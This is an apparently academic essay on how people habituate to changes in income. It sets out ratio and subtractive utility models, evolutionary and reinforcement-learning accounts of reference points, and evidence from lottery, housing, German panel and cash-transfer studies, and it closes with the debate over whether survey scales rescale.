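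On this view, Ana's old salary matters only through what it led her to expect. If she had been counting on 90,000, 60,000 is a disappointment. If Ben arranged his pay cut two years ago, he may feel no loss when it arrives. But old expectations don't lose their effect at once. Kőszegi and Rabin think that someone who learns five minutes beforehand that a long-expected $100 isn't coming will still feel its loss. In a later paper, *Reference-Dependent Consumption Plans*, they model gains and losses as coming from recent changes in people's beliefs about what they will consume. Ben might then feel the loss most on the day he learned of the pay cut.

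Kőszegi and Rabin also put absolute levels back into the formula:

u = m(c) + μ(m(c) − m(r)).

Here m(c) is consumption utility, which depends only on what the person has. The function μ turns the difference from the reference level r into a feeling of gain or loss, and like v it is steeper for losses. They keep m because people care about more than gains and losses. Suppose someone's reference level of water is a quart below what she needs to survive. An extra quart would please her much more than losing a quart would upset her, despite her loss aversion.

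To complete the model, they assume that people correctly predict their own behaviour. They call this an extreme version of a realistic assumption. They also admit that deciding which expectations count as recent takes judgement.

### Two formulas for Ana and Ben

The ratio model is simpler:

u = ln c − a ln r.

In this formula, u is experienced utility, c is present income, r is the baseline, and a is the strength of habituation, from 0 to 1. The logarithm makes marginal utility diminish, since every doubling of income adds the same 0.69 to u. If a = 1, the formula reduces to ln(c / r), so only the ratio of present income to the baseline matters. With incomes in thousands, c is 60 for both people, and r is 30 for Ana and 120 for Ben.

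| Strength of habituation (a) | Ana now | Ben now | Both, once the baseline is 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.09 | 4.09 | 4.09 |
| 0.6 | 2.05 | 1.22 | 1.64 |
| 1 | 0.69 | −0.69 | 0 |

For example, when a = 0.6, Ana's utility is 4.09 − 0.6 × 3.40 = 2.05. The rows are not comparable with each other, because the level of utility depends on the unit of money unless a = 1. Counting in single units instead of thousands would add 2.76 to every number in the middle row, but the gap of 0.83 between Ana and Ben would stay the same. Zero has a natural meaning only when a = 1, where it means that people have exactly what they are used to.

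The ratio model is a special case of Kőszegi and Rabin's formula. Let m(c) be ln c, and let μ multiply gains and losses alike by a constant g, so that there is no loss aversion. Their formula becomes

u = ln c + g(ln c − ln r) = (1 + g) ln c − g ln r.

Dividing by 1 + g changes only the unit and gives the ratio model with a = g / (1 + g). If a is 0.6, a gain or loss therefore counts one and a half times as much as the consumption utility behind it. If a is 1, absolute levels do not count at all. The ratio model does not include loss aversion. When a = 1, Ana's doubling and Ben's halving are equal and opposite, whereas with loss aversion the halving would weigh more.

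A model of habituation also needs a rule for how the baseline moves. A simple one is

ln r(next year) = ln r + s(ln c − ln r),

where s is the speed of habituation, from 0 to 1. If s = 1, next year's baseline is this year's income. If s = 0.5, the baseline covers half the remaining distance each year, measured in proportions. Ana's baseline rises from 30 to 42, 50 and 55, and with a = 0.6 her utility falls from 2.05 to 1.85, 1.74 and 1.69. Ben's baseline falls from 120 to 85, 71 and 65, and his utility rises from 1.22 to 1.43, 1.53 and 1.59. A person can get used to things quickly but only slightly, with a high s and a low a, or slowly but almost completely.

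In the subtractive model the baseline comes off the income before the logarithm:

u = ln(c − a r).

We can think of a r as the income a person needs just to keep up the life they are used to. With a = 0.4, Ana needs 12 of her 60 for this and Ben needs 48 of his. Her utility is ln 48 = 3.87 and his is ln 12 = 2.48, and both become ln 36 = 3.58 once their baselines reach 60. With a = 0.5, Ben has nothing left over and his utility is undefined. The model therefore cannot describe someone whose income has halved and who is strongly attached to the old one (a of 0.5 or more), unless we add a rule that keeps c − a r above zero.

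Both models rank Ana above Ben, and in both the difference disappears with time. They differ in how much of the benefit of a raise lasts. If Ana was fully used to 30 before her raise to 60, the ratio model with a = 0.6 gives her an initial utility gain of 0.69 but a lasting gain of only 0.28. The subtractive model with a = 0.4 gives her an initial gain of 0.98 and a lasting gain of 0.69, the same as she would have had without habituation. In the subtractive model, people overreact to changes and then return to the utility that the plain logarithm would give. Someone who believes that habituation permanently reduces the benefit of being rich needs something like the ratio model.

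The two models also differ on who should get an extra 1,000. In the ratio model, it raises utility by ln(61/60), or 0.017, for both Ana and Ben, because their baselines affect how they feel but not how much extra money helps. In the subtractive model with a = 0.4, it raises Ana's utility by 0.021 and Ben's by 0.080, almost four times as much. If the same formula and the same a apply to both of them, a helper who uses the subtractive model will give the money to Ben, who used to be rich.

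### The sum that collapses

The ratio model has a striking consequence when habituation is complete and immediate. Suppose that a = 1 and that the baseline is always last period's income. Utility in period t is then ln(c_t / c_(t-1)), and the total over T periods is

ln(c_1 / c_0) + ln(c_2 / c_1) + … + ln(c_T / c_(T-1)) = ln(c_T / c_0).

Each income between the first and the last appears once as a numerator and once as a denominator, so these incomes cancel and only the first and last affect the total.

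Two careers both start at an income of 30 and end at 60. In the first, income jumps to 120, stays there for a year and then falls to 60, giving yearly utilities of 1.39, 0 and −0.69. In the second, income drops to 15, stays there for a year and then rises to 60, giving −0.69, 0 and 1.39. Both totals are 0.69, and they would be the same if the middle stretch lasted thirty years instead of two. A helper who believed these totals measured welfare would see no point in relieving decades of poverty in the middle of someone's life, but would value a pay rise just before the end.

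Few people would accept that conclusion, so we must reject at least one of the assumptions. Letting the baseline move slowly doesn't help much. Under the updating rule above, each year's utility equals that year's change in ln r divided by s, so total utility again reduces to a single difference, the overall change in ln r divided by s. Earlier incomes then affect the total only through their effect on the final baseline.

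What makes the difference is a. For any a, with last period's income as the baseline, the total is

(1 − a) × (the sum of ln c_1 to ln c_T) + a × ln(c_T / c_0).

At a = 0.6, the career that went through an income of 120 totals 5.88 and the one that went through 15 totals 4.22. When a = 1, every steady income feels neutral, whether it is 15 or 120, so long stretches of wealth or poverty add nothing to the total. Someone who finds this absurd can hold that real habituation is incomplete, which is a question for field evidence, or can deny, as an objectivist would, that a life's welfare is the sum of its feelings.

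### Why minds might use a baseline

It isn't obvious why people's feelings should fade. Rayo and Becker (2007), in *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness*, treat happiness as a measuring tool for ranking possible actions. They compare it to the eye, which widens its pupil in the dark to tell faint lights apart.

Suppose a forager has to choose where to look for fruit. In their 2005 draft, Rayo and Becker assume two limits on her happiness. It has a highest and a lowest possible level because the brain is finite, and she cannot tell two options apart if the difference in expected happiness is too small. Say that happiness runs from 0 to 1 and that she notices only differences of more than 0.05. If the scale stretches evenly from 0 to 100 kilos of fruit, a place that yields 58 kilos feels no better to her than one that yields 54. If the scale covers only the range from 50 to 60 kilos, the difference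 is 0.4 and she goes to the better place. But when a good season raises the yields to between 80 and 90 kilos, every place gives her the maximum happiness of 1, and she cannot tell them apart unless the scale shifts.

The argument needs both limits. If happiness had no highest or lowest level, it could rise so steeply with output that even tiny differences became noticeable. If the forager could perceive every difference in happiness, any scale on which more fruit felt better would lead her to the right choice. Given both limits, Rayo and Becker prove that the best scale is a single step. The forager is as happy as possible if her output reaches a threshold, and as unhappy as possible if it doesn't. As the smallest noticeable difference shrinks to zero, the threshold approaches the output she should expect if she chooses well. The step is abrupt because the model assumes that no level of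 happiness within the limits strains the body. If levels far from neutral do strain it, the step becomes a smooth S-shaped curve.

The baseline depends on how conditions change over time. If each period's conditions equal the last period's plus a random shock, the best forecast of today's output is yesterday's, so yesterday's output becomes the baseline. This is also the baseline that makes the sum collapse. Only luck then affects happiness, and expected happiness is the same in every period, however much fruit there is. If conditions depend on several past periods, the baseline is a weighted average of past outputs and moves more slowly.

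Rayo and Becker explain comparison with others in the same way. When everyone has the same weather, comparing one's harvest with a neighbour's helps to show how much of it was due to skill. A neighbour's past harvests have the opposite effect to his current one, so people get used to rich neighbours too. A man whose neighbour has always been wealthier should mind less than one whose neighbour has just overtaken him.

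The argument assumes that natural selection has reached the best design for ancestral conditions, and that people still have that design. It also assumes that wider limits or finer discrimination would use some of the body's resources, and that people choose whatever they expect to make them happiest now. The last assumption matters because a person who understood the system might otherwise try to manipulate it. If the baseline simply follows past output, doing badly today lowers tomorrow's baseline, so holding back now could make the person happier later. This could not work if the baseline were the person's best estimate of what they could have achieved.

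In *The pursuit of happiness*, Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022) tested a related idea with simulated learners. Each learner moved around a grid of 49 squares with walls, poison and one square of food worth 1 point, and learned by trial and error which moves led to reward. The researchers built its reward signal from up to three parts: the points themselves, the points minus what the learner expected from that move, and the points minus a fixed aspiration level. The second part behaved like habituation because the learner's expectations changed with experience. The researchers searched for the weights on these parts that let the learners collect the most points.

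When the food stayed in one place and the learner could remain there, learners with only the aspiration signal averaged 2,097 points, against 1,322 for those rewarded with plain points. Any square without food scored below the aspiration level, so the aspiration learners soon left it for squares they hadn't tried. Learners with only the expectation signal averaged 1,447, little better than plain points given how widely the results varied. When finding the food sent the learner to a random square, the expectation signal gave no real advantage, with 385 points against 383 for plain points.

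Its benefit appeared when the food moved every 1,250 steps. Learners with plain points averaged 840, those with the expectation signal 1,483, those with the aspiration signal 2,669, and those with both signals 2,846. Dubey and colleagues explain the difference with a smaller example that has four squares. The estimated value of staying at the food rose towards 100 for a learner with plain points, but only to about 1 for one with both relative signals. When the food disappeared, the plain-points learner's inflated estimate took a long time to fall, so it kept waiting at an empty square. These results support the idea that habituation helps in a changing world, but much of the gain came from a fixed aspiration level, which isn't habituation.

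The aspiration signal also caused problems. In a larger grid where food was harder to reach, some learners began avoiding the food because finding it returned them to a starting square they had learned to value very negatively. Adding the expectation signal prevented this. Learners also stayed dissatisfied when their options were very similar, and the most successful ones usually received a moderately negative signal over their lifetimes.

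Dubey and colleagues call that moderate unhappiness, which assumes that a learner's happiness equals its reward signal. They also set the aspiration level themselves, tuning it to each environment. Their learners had no map of the grid and explored mostly through occasional random moves. The aspiration signal happened to compensate for this weakness, so a learner that explored better might gain less from it. *Exploration Through Introspection* (2026) adds pain to similar reward signals. For its best learner with chronic pain and an expectation signal, reaching food raised momentary wellbeing from below zero to only about zero.

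Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, starts from a different question: how could an agent choose its own goals? He proposes that it should pursue goals for which it expects positive prediction errors, meaning rewards better than it predicted. The expected total of these errors, with later ones counting for less, simplifies in the same way as the sum of log incomes. It reduces to V − V̂, the true value of pursuing the goal minus the agent's current estimate of that value. Once the agent has learned what a goal is worth, this difference is zero and the agent moves on to another goal.

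Gershman also considers a mixture of value and surprise, V − (1 − α)V̂. It has the same form as the ratio model, with V in place of ln c, V̂ in place of ln r and 1 − α in place of a. The baseline is a forecast, as it is for Kőszegi and Rabin, rather than a memory of past income. Gershman connects the proposal with habituation and with people's preference for rising pay, which some choose even when it lowers their total income.

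The collapse requires the agent's estimate to stay fixed, or nearly so, while the errors add up. Applying the result to Ana and Ben also requires assuming that people feel the same quantity that guides their choice of goals, whereas Gershman's theory is mainly about the choice. He leaves it to future experiments to test whether the method works with many goals and whether it predicts the ones people choose. He sees it as an advantage of the method that an agent could not reach permanent bliss by making everything rewarding, because its estimates would rise to match.

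## How far people get used to wealth

Theory doesn't settle how strong habituation is (a in the ratio model) or how fast it works (s). Economists and psychologists have tried to measure both by questioning people who became richer or poorer. Habituation shows up as a difference between early and late answers, so a study that questions people only once, long after the change, can show how much of the effect remains but not how much has faded.

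### Lottery winners and accident victims

In 1978 the psychologists Philip Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman published the best-known study of the subject. They interviewed 22 winners of the Illinois State Lottery, 29 people recently paralysed in accidents, and a comparison group of 22 people from the phone book who lived in the same areas as the winners. Everyone rated their present happiness from 0 to 5. The winners averaged 4.00, the comparison group 3.82 and the accident victims 2.96.

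The accident victims rated their happiness almost a point lower than the comparison group did, but their average was still above the middle of the scale. That surprised many readers and may be why popular accounts often claim, wrongly, that the winners and the accident victims ended up equally happy, or that both groups went back to normal.

The sample of 22 winners is too small to give a precise result. *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being* (Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini, 2020) converts the winners' result into an effect of 0.014 standard deviations per $100,000, with a standard error of 0.025. (A standard deviation measures how widely answers vary. Usually about two thirds of people are within one standard deviation of the average.) For the average prize, which was $1.18 million in 2011 prices, the margin of error runs from about 0.4 standard deviations below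 the comparison group to 0.7 above it. The study is therefore compatible with both complete habituation and a large, lasting gain.

### The Swedish lottery study

Lindqvist and colleagues studied many more winners and made a better comparison. People who buy a lot of tickets win more often and may also differ in other ways, so they compared only players whose prizes differed by chance. One of the lotteries they studied, Kombi, is a monthly subscription that raises money for the Swedish Social Democratic Party. The researchers matched each Kombi winner of at least a million kronor (about $145,000) with four players of the same sex and age who held the same number of tickets in that month's draw and did not win a large prize.

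The other prizes came from Triss, a scratch card whose luckiest buyers draw another prize on television. Some draw a lump sum of between $7,000 and $700,000, and others a monthly income for ten to fifty years. Here the researchers compared people who drew the same kind of prize in the same year under the same rules.

In 2016 Statistics Sweden posted a questionnaire to players whose draws had taken place between 1994 and 2011. The letter did not mention lotteries. It brought in 3,362 responses (69%), including some by telephone, 5 to 22 years after the draw. The researchers had published their plan of analysis before they saw any answers, so they could not choose the most striking calculation afterwards. They estimated these effects for each $100,000 won, after tax:

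| Measure | Effect (standard deviations) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with finances | 0.067 | 0.012 |
| Satisfaction with life | 0.037 | 0.014 |
| Happiness | 0.016 | 0.014 |
| Mental health | 0.013 | 0.016 |

The two effects on satisfaction are probably real, because each estimate is more than twice its standard error, which rarely happens by chance. The effects on happiness and mental health are too small to distinguish from zero.

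An effect of 0.037 standard deviations is only 0.07 points on the 0 to 10 scale for life satisfaction. Using German data, Lindqvist and colleagues estimated that commuting 25 to 40 minutes less a day would have a similar effect. But $100,000 spread over twenty years is only about $6,000 a year. On that basis, their estimate implies that doubling someone's income would raise life satisfaction by about half a point, which is roughly the difference between Swedes whose incomes differ by a factor of two.

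The gain in life satisfaction did not shrink with time. Among people questioned at least 11 years after the draw, it was 0.058 standard deviations per $100,000. Winners had spent part of their money by then, so the gain might have shrunk even without habituation. Only the effect on satisfaction with finances was smaller for those who had won longer ago. Early winners may differ from late ones, since the year of winning was not randomly assigned, but these figures are hard to reconcile with complete habituation.

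The results don't show how strong partial habituation is, because the researchers questioned nobody within five years of a win. Suppose that $100,000 still adds 0.037 standard deviations after a decade. Then a, the share of the initial effect that has faded, is 0 if the money added the same amount in the first month and 0.9 if it added ten times as much.

The results for happiness and mental health matter more to anyone who takes experienced utility as the standard. People answer the life-satisfaction question by judging their lives as a whole, whereas in the mental-health questionnaire they report how often they have had particular good and bad feelings in the past two weeks. The happiness question falls somewhere between the two. The winners may have felt much better for a year or two and then got used to being rich, or the money may never have done much for their everyday feelings, leaving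 them nothing to get used to. A small lasting effect is also possible, since the margins of error for happiness and mental health both extend to about 0.04 standard deviations.

The difference between how winners judge their lives and how they feel is probably real, because Lindqvist and colleagues could reject the hypothesis that happiness or mental health had risen as much as life satisfaction. When they held satisfaction with finances constant, the effect on life satisfaction fell by 73%. Winners seem to be more satisfied with their lives largely because they are more satisfied with their finances.

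Earlier lottery studies found much larger effects, but they are poor evidence. One British study of 137 winners, whose prizes averaged $8,800, implies that $100,000 would improve mental health by almost three standard deviations, enough to move an average person near the top of the population. A later British study of 674 winners found no clear effect on life satisfaction after one year and a very large one after two, whereas habituation would make the effect shrink over time.

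The most likely explanation is chance. A Swedish study from 2005, with 626 winners, also reported a significant improvement in mental health. Lindqvist and colleagues calculate that if the true effect were 0.044 standard deviations, the largest effect consistent with their own results, that study had a 6.5% chance of detecting it. A significant result from a study with so little statistical power overstates the effect nearly sevenfold on average and has the wrong sign about one time in six. Effects may be larger soon after a win than years later, but not by enough to explain the British estimates.

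### New houses in Latin American slums

Swedish lottery players have roughly average incomes. Several researchers had supposed that habituation mostly affects people whose basic needs are already met, and that people who get proper shelter for the first time will keep appreciating it. Galiani, Gertler and Undurraga (2015), in *The Half-Life of Happiness*, tested this with families in El Salvador, Mexico and Uruguay who lived in shacks made of cardboard, tin and plastic, often with dirt floors.

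A charity called TECHO offered some families a prefabricated house of 18 square metres with insulated walls, a tin roof and a raised floor, but no kitchen, bathroom or plumbing. Each house cost less than $1,000, and the family paid a tenth. TECHO could not build for everyone, so it held a lottery in each of 74 settlements, which had 2,373 eligible households in total. More than 85% of the families offered a house accepted, and the others could not afford their share. The interviewers came from separate survey firms and never mentioned TECHO.

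TECHO built the houses in two phases, but all the follow-up interviews in a country took place at the same time, when families in the first phase had been in their houses for about 24 months and families in the second for about 16. Before building began, 27% of households in both phases were satisfied with their quality of life. In the settlements with 16 months' exposure, the share was 26 percentage points higher among families offered a house than among those not offered one (leaving out people who did not answer the question). In the settlements with 24 months' exposure, the difference was only about 10 points, so some 60% of the gain had gone after eight more months. Satisfaction with floors, walls, roofs and protection from rain also lost between 41% and 55% of its initial gain.

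The researchers checked for explanations of the decline other than habituation. The older houses were in no worse condition than the newer ones, and the families in them had not become poorer. If the initial pleasure had come from overtaking the neighbours, the gain should have lasted longer for the poorest families, who moved up the most. Instead, it faded at the same pace for richer and poorer families.

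There are still reasons for caution. The two phases took place in different settlements, so the researchers compared different families and never saw the same family's satisfaction fall. The order of the settlements was also not chosen at random. The proportion of the gain that disappeared was about the same in each country, even though the phases were five months apart in Mexico and ten in Uruguay, and a longer gap should have produced more fading. Families in new houses may also have kept feeling better but come to expect more before they would call themselves satisfied.

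Galiani and colleagues rejected complete habituation at 24 months. In the version of the paper published in 2018, they fitted a model of habituation to the data and forecast that the whole effect would be gone by 28 months. Nobody observed this, and with only two points in time, the forecast depends heavily on the assumed shape of the decline. A straight line through the two points reaches zero at about 29 months. If the gain instead shrank by the same percentage every month, a quarter of the 16-month gain would remain at 28 months.

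Even after part of the gain had faded, a house costing less than $1,000 left families with 24 months' exposure about 0.25 standard deviations more satisfied with life than families without an offer. In Sweden, $100,000 raised life satisfaction by 0.037 standard deviations. Standard deviations may not be comparable between the two places, but the difference is far too large for that to explain it. Strong habituation among the poor is therefore not a reason to give money to people who are already comfortable instead.

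Other studies of housing differ on how long the benefits last. According to Galiani and colleagues, people in Germany who moved to a better home were still more satisfied with their housing five years later, but no more satisfied with their lives. The American programme Moving to Opportunity helped poor families leave the poorest neighbourhoods, and their wellbeing was still higher after 10 to 15 years. People may get used to a better home more easily than to a better neighbourhood, because a neighbourhood keeps affecting what happens to them, for instance whether they feel safe walking home.

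### The Easterlin paradox

In 1974 the economist Richard Easterlin pointed out that at any given time, richer people in a country report being happier than poorer people, yet average happiness in the United States had stayed flat since the Second World War while incomes had risen considerably. This apparent conflict is now known as the Easterlin paradox. Other researchers have found the same pattern in several other countries, though in a few, average wellbeing has risen with income.

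Diminishing marginal utility explains part of this, because it implies that growth adds less happiness in a rich country than in a poor one. But within rich countries, richer people are still happier than poorer people, so extra money, or something that goes with it, must make a difference. Comparison with others accounts for both facts, since a general rise in incomes leaves everyone's rank unchanged.

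Habituation alone can explain why average happiness stays flat as incomes rise, but not why people who have been rich for decades are happier than people who have been poor for decades. If people got completely used to any income, that difference would disappear. Either habituation is incomplete, or richer people have some other advantage that doesn't fade.

Di Tella, Haisken-De New and MacCulloch (2007), in *Happiness Adaptation to Income and to Status in an Individual Panel*, looked for such an advantage in the status of people's jobs. They used data from 1984 to 2000 on 7,812 people in a survey that asked the same West Germans the same questions every year. The survey recorded life satisfaction from 0 to 10, household income after tax, and occupation, which the researchers converted into a prestige score between 1 and 90. They compared each person with themselves in other years, which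 removed the effect of a permanently cheerful or gloomy temperament.

They then estimated how satisfaction this year depends on income this year and in each of the four years before. With other influences held constant, the result was

satisfaction = 0.23 ln(income now) − 0.04 ln(1 year ago) − 0.07 ln(2 years ago) − 0.06 ln(3 years ago) + 0.02 ln(4 years ago).

The coefficients on past income add up to −0.15, so for a given income today, people are less satisfied if they used to earn more, as habituation predicts. The equation is the ratio model in different units, with a mixture of the past four years' incomes as the baseline and a = 0.15/0.23, or about 0.65. The effect of a permanent raise falls from 0.23 to 0.08 within four years. For someone whose income doubles, as Ana's did, satisfaction is 0.16 points higher on the scale at first and 0.06 points higher in the end.

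Di Tella and colleagues conclude that no significant effect of income survives the fourth year, because they could not distinguish the remaining 0.08 from zero. But the margin of error is wide enough that the estimate is also compatible with a lasting effect of twice that size, so it isn't evidence of complete habituation. When they used three past years instead of four, which let them include more observations, the effect fell only from 0.25 to 0.14, and the remainder was clearly above zero. This puts a at 0.44.

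The German effects are also surprisingly small. The Swedish lottery implies a long-run effect of income about three times the *immediate* effect in Germany. One likely reason is that survey incomes contain errors and temporary fluctuations, which make the effect of income look weaker than it is. Another is that lottery money comes without extra work, while a bigger salary may mean longer hours.

The effect of job status on satisfaction did not fade. It started at 0.16 and, if anything, grew to about 0.24 after four years. Averaged over five years, an increase of one standard deviation in status went with as much extra satisfaction as an increase of 2.85 standard deviations in income. A small error in the estimated income effect would change this ratio a great deal, because the ratio is calculated by dividing by that effect, which is close to zero. Status also stayed the same in 81% of the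 year-to-year comparisons, so the estimates rely on relatively few changes.

If the result is right, it helps to explain the paradox. Richer people tend to have more prestigious jobs and keep enjoying the prestige, while the extra satisfaction from a general rise in incomes mostly wears off. Average income in the survey rose by 12% between 1986 and 2000, which by these estimates would have added 0.03 points to life satisfaction at first and 0.01 in the long run. Either change would be hard to detect in a national survey, so if average satisfaction stayed flat over a period like this, that is weak evidence for habituation.

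The average also combines groups with different results. Women, employees and supporters of left-wing parties got used to changes in income, while men, the self-employed and supporters of right-wing parties showed little or no sign of doing so. These comparisons use smaller samples, so some of the differences may be due to chance. If they are real, the helper would need different values of a for Ana and Ben, and would have to guess them from traits such as their politics.

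### Poverty and monthly payments

People may adapt less to getting poorer than to getting richer. *Adaptation to Poverty in Long-Run Panel Data* (Clark, d'Ambrosio and Ghislandi, 2016) followed almost 54,000 people in Germany between 1985 and 2012. Life satisfaction fell when people became poor, and fell further the poorer they were. It showed little sign of recovering while they remained poor.

People may fail to get used to poverty because it brings new troubles every month, such as an unpaid bill, a broken washing machine or an invitation they have to refuse. Galiani and colleagues suggest that something else, such as a loss of productivity, may both make people poor and keep them dissatisfied. But Clark and colleagues found no cause of becoming poor that explained why people didn't adapt.

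Adults who become poor in a rich country don't seem to become content, which weakens one premise of the argument from contentment under deprivation, at least for them. People who have been poor since birth, like many of those Sen had in mind, could still be content.

In an American experiment, the economist Sarah Miller and her colleagues studied 1,000 adults on low incomes who received $1,000 a month for three years, alongside 2,000 who received $50 a month. The larger payments reduced stress and improved mental health in the first year, but the improvement had gone by the second, while the money was still arriving. One would expect a more lasting benefit if poverty keeps hurting people. Habituation is an obvious explanation, but prices also rose quickly during those years, and the recipients knew that the payments would stop.

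### Complete, partial or absent

| Change | Measure | Time since the change | Habituation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery win (Sweden) | Life satisfaction | 5 to 22 years | Not complete, and no further fading in this period |
| Lottery win (Sweden) | Happiness, mental health | 5 to 22 years | Unknown, since there may never have been an effect |
| Better house (Latin American slums) | Satisfaction with quality of life | 16 to 24 months | Partial, about 60% of the gain |
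| Change in income (Germany) | Life satisfaction | 3 to 4 years | Partial, about 44% to 65% |
| Change in job status (Germany) | Life satisfaction | 4 years | No sign of any |
| Fall into poverty (Germany) | Life satisfaction | As long as the poverty lasts | Little or none |
| $1,000 a month (United States) | Stress, mental health | 1 to 2 years | Apparently complete |

The strict hedonic treadmill fits the evidence on life satisfaction poorly, since none of these studies establishes complete habituation. It fits the evidence on measures closer to everyday feeling better, though that evidence is limited.

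None of the studies fits Ben well. Lottery prizes are all gains, and Ben, on 60,000 a year, has not fallen into poverty. Analyses of the German panel mostly treat rises and falls in income alike, but Di Tella and colleagues made one tentative attempt to separate them. They estimate that someone on the average income of 60,971 marks was about as satisfied as someone on 63,195 whose income had just dropped by 2,721. A recent loss therefore seems to reduce satisfaction beyond the effect of the lower income itself, as loss aversion would predict.

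If the helper ignores this and applies the panel's estimates to both people, Ana should currently answer between 0.15 and 0.21 points higher than Ben on the 0 to 10 scale. Answers in the panel had a standard deviation of 1.74 points, so differences unrelated to past income are far larger. Someone who knew only their salary histories and bet that Ana was more satisfied would be right about 53% of the time. Even if the true effect were three times as large, they would be right less than 60% of the time.

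## Self-reports: a changed feeling or a changed scale

Most of the evidence on habituation comes from survey answers, which can change even when people's feelings don't. Suppose Ana called her life a 7 when she earned 30,000 and still calls it a 7 now that she earns more. She may have got used to the extra money and feel as she did before. Or she may feel better but rate more strictly, so that a feeling she would once have called a 9 now gets a 7. The reporting function is the rule by which a person turns a feeling into a number on a survey scale, and rescaling is a change in that rule.

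### Two explanations for the same answers

Let LS be reported life satisfaction, h the feeling behind it and f the reporting function, with c for income and r for the baseline as before. Under habituation,

LS = f(h(c, r)),

and under rescaling,

LS = f(h(c), r).

In the first equation, the baseline changes the feeling, and the person reports that feeling by a fixed rule. In the second, the feeling depends only on income, and the baseline changes only how strictly the person rates it.

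A changed feeling and a changed scale can produce the same survey answers. In the ratio model, Ana, with income c and baseline r, feels ln c − a ln r and reports that number plus a constant to fit the survey's scale. Under rescaling, she feels ln c, marks it down by a ln r because her standards have risen, and reports ln c − a ln r plus the same constant. The answers agree for every income and every baseline, so a bigger survey of the same kind would not help distinguish the two explanations.

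Both processes could also be at work. If a baseline lowers the feeling by b ln r and the marking by another d ln r, the survey shows only the sum, b + d. Di Tella and colleagues' German results imply a value of about 0.65 for a, which is an estimate of this sum. True habituation could account for all of it or none. In the first case Ana loses about two thirds of the benefit of her raise within a few years, and in the second she keeps the whole benefit and only the way she marks the scale changes.

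The same ambiguity affects the flat averages behind the Easterlin paradox. Many surveys use a question introduced by the psychologist Hadley Cantril. People imagine a ladder that runs from 0, the worst possible life for them, to 10, the best, and say which step they are on. The economist Angus Deaton called the best possible life "a shifting standard", which rises with living standards. If people can imagine better lives than their parents could, a 7 now represents a better life than it did a generation ago.

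*Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?* (Prati and Senik, 2026, Journal of Public Economics) describes several attempts to separate the two explanations, none of them decisive. One study compared winners and losers of a lottery for migration to New Zealand. The winners' real incomes rose considerably, and they rated their position higher than before they moved, yet they did not report greater wellbeing. The researchers attributed this to rescaling, but people who had got used to their new lives could have given the same answers.

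### Correcting the scale with memories

Prati and Senik's own approach is to assume that rescaling is the explanation and work out what people's satisfaction would then have been. They describe the scale with two numbers. The shift, k, is how far the bottom of the scale has moved up since the first survey. The stretch, d, is how many times longer the scale has become from bottom to top. Both are in units of the original scale, and so is the feeling h. The reported score is then

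LS = (h − k) / d.

If the scale stretches by a factor of 1.1 and its bottom stays fixed, a person whose satisfaction is 8 reports 8 / 1.1, or about 7.3. If the whole scale instead moves up by 2, the same person reports 6.

Nobody can observe h, k or d, so Prati and Senik need more information than the reported scores. They get it from memories. Between 1959 and 2008, surveys in the United States asked people not only where they stood on the ladder but also where they had stood five years earlier. Someone who answers both questions in one interview presumably uses the same scale for both. The difference between the two answers therefore measures the change in feeling, in today's units:

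LS now − LS remembered = (h now − h then) / d.

When people rate their present and past feelings together, a shift in how they use the scale affects both ratings equally and cancels out of the difference. Comparing the remembered rating with the one they gave at the time shows how the scale has shifted.

In the surveys of 1959 to 1963, Americans gave themselves an average rating of 6.59. In the surveys of 1964 to 1968, the average was 6.81, but when people rated where they had stood five years earlier, the average was 5.92, which is 0.67 points below the average reported at the time.

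Some of that gap may be faulty memory. To estimate how much, Prati and Senik interviewed 1,647 Americans twice in January 2024, two weeks apart. People's idea of the best possible life changes little in that time, so any average difference between the first answer and the later memory of it should be a memory error. On average, people remembered their satisfaction as 0.12 points lower than they had reported. Adding 0.12 to the remembered 5.92 gives 6.04, which leaves a gap of 0.55.

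One gap is not enough to estimate both a shift and a stretch, so Prati and Senik calculate two versions. If the scale only shifted, it moved up by 0.55, and satisfaction in the second period was 6.81 + 0.55 = 7.36 on the original scale. If it only stretched, it stretched by a factor of 6.59 / 6.04 = 1.09, and satisfaction was 6.81 × 1.09 = 7.43. They then repeat the calculation for each five-year period and chain the results.

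| United States | 1959–63 | 2004–08 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported satisfaction | 6.59 | 7.11 | 1.1 |
| Corrected, shift only | 6.59 | 12.68 | 1.9 |
| Corrected, stretch only | 6.59 | 17.21 | 2.6 |
| Real income per person (dollars) | 18,562 | 50,770 | 2.7 |

Corrected satisfaction roughly doubles in one version. In the other, it rises more than two and a half times, almost as much as income. Even the small rise in reported satisfaction may not be real, since it coincides with changes in which survey was used to ask the question.

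The corrected figures are hard to take literally. On the original scale, 10 was the best life that people could imagine around 1960, yet the average American of 2008 scores well above it in both versions. In the shift-only version, the worst possible life in 2008 scores 5.57, not far below the average life half a century earlier, even though people still lost children and fell ill with cancer. Prati and Senik themselves doubt that the scale merely shifted.

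### What people remember

Prati and Senik do not prove that rescaling happened. To correct the reported series, they assume no habituation at all, just as the usual reading of that series assumes no rescaling. They call both assumptions "implausibly extreme" and expect the truth to lie between them.

Richard Easterlin thought instead that people who are asked about their past satisfaction recall their past *circumstances* and judge them by present standards. Suppose Ana, who says 7 today and said 7 on her old salary, now tells an interviewer that she was a 5 back then. Prati and Senik would conclude that she has gained two points on today's scale. Easterlin would conclude that she felt just as good then as she does now, and that the 5 is her estimate of how she would feel if she had to go back to earning 30,000.

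The memory correction doesn't address this possibility. Hardly anyone's income or aspirations change in two weeks, so the January 2024 interviews could not have revealed an error that comes from judging old circumstances by new standards. Such an error could be large after five years. In the American series, the average gap between what people said at the time and what they said five years later is 0.74 points, and a memory error of that size would remove the whole shift. Prati and Senik tried values up to 0.6 and found that corrected satisfaction still rose, but at 0.6 the shift-only version ends at about 8.4 instead of 12.7.

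They defend the claim that memory error is constant with a test in which 557 people in Britain recalled their incomes. The average mistake was about the same for income one year earlier as for income two years earlier. This is useful evidence about ordinary forgetting, but it doesn't bear on Easterlin's explanation, because the correct income bracket doesn't depend on what the person has come to expect.

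Reto Odermatt and Alois Stutzer studied the errors people make when predicting their satisfaction after major life events, and attributed them mainly to adaptation. They also compared people's past answers with their memories of those answers. According to Prati and Senik, the two used part of a German panel and concluded that rescaling could not fully explain the changes in satisfaction.

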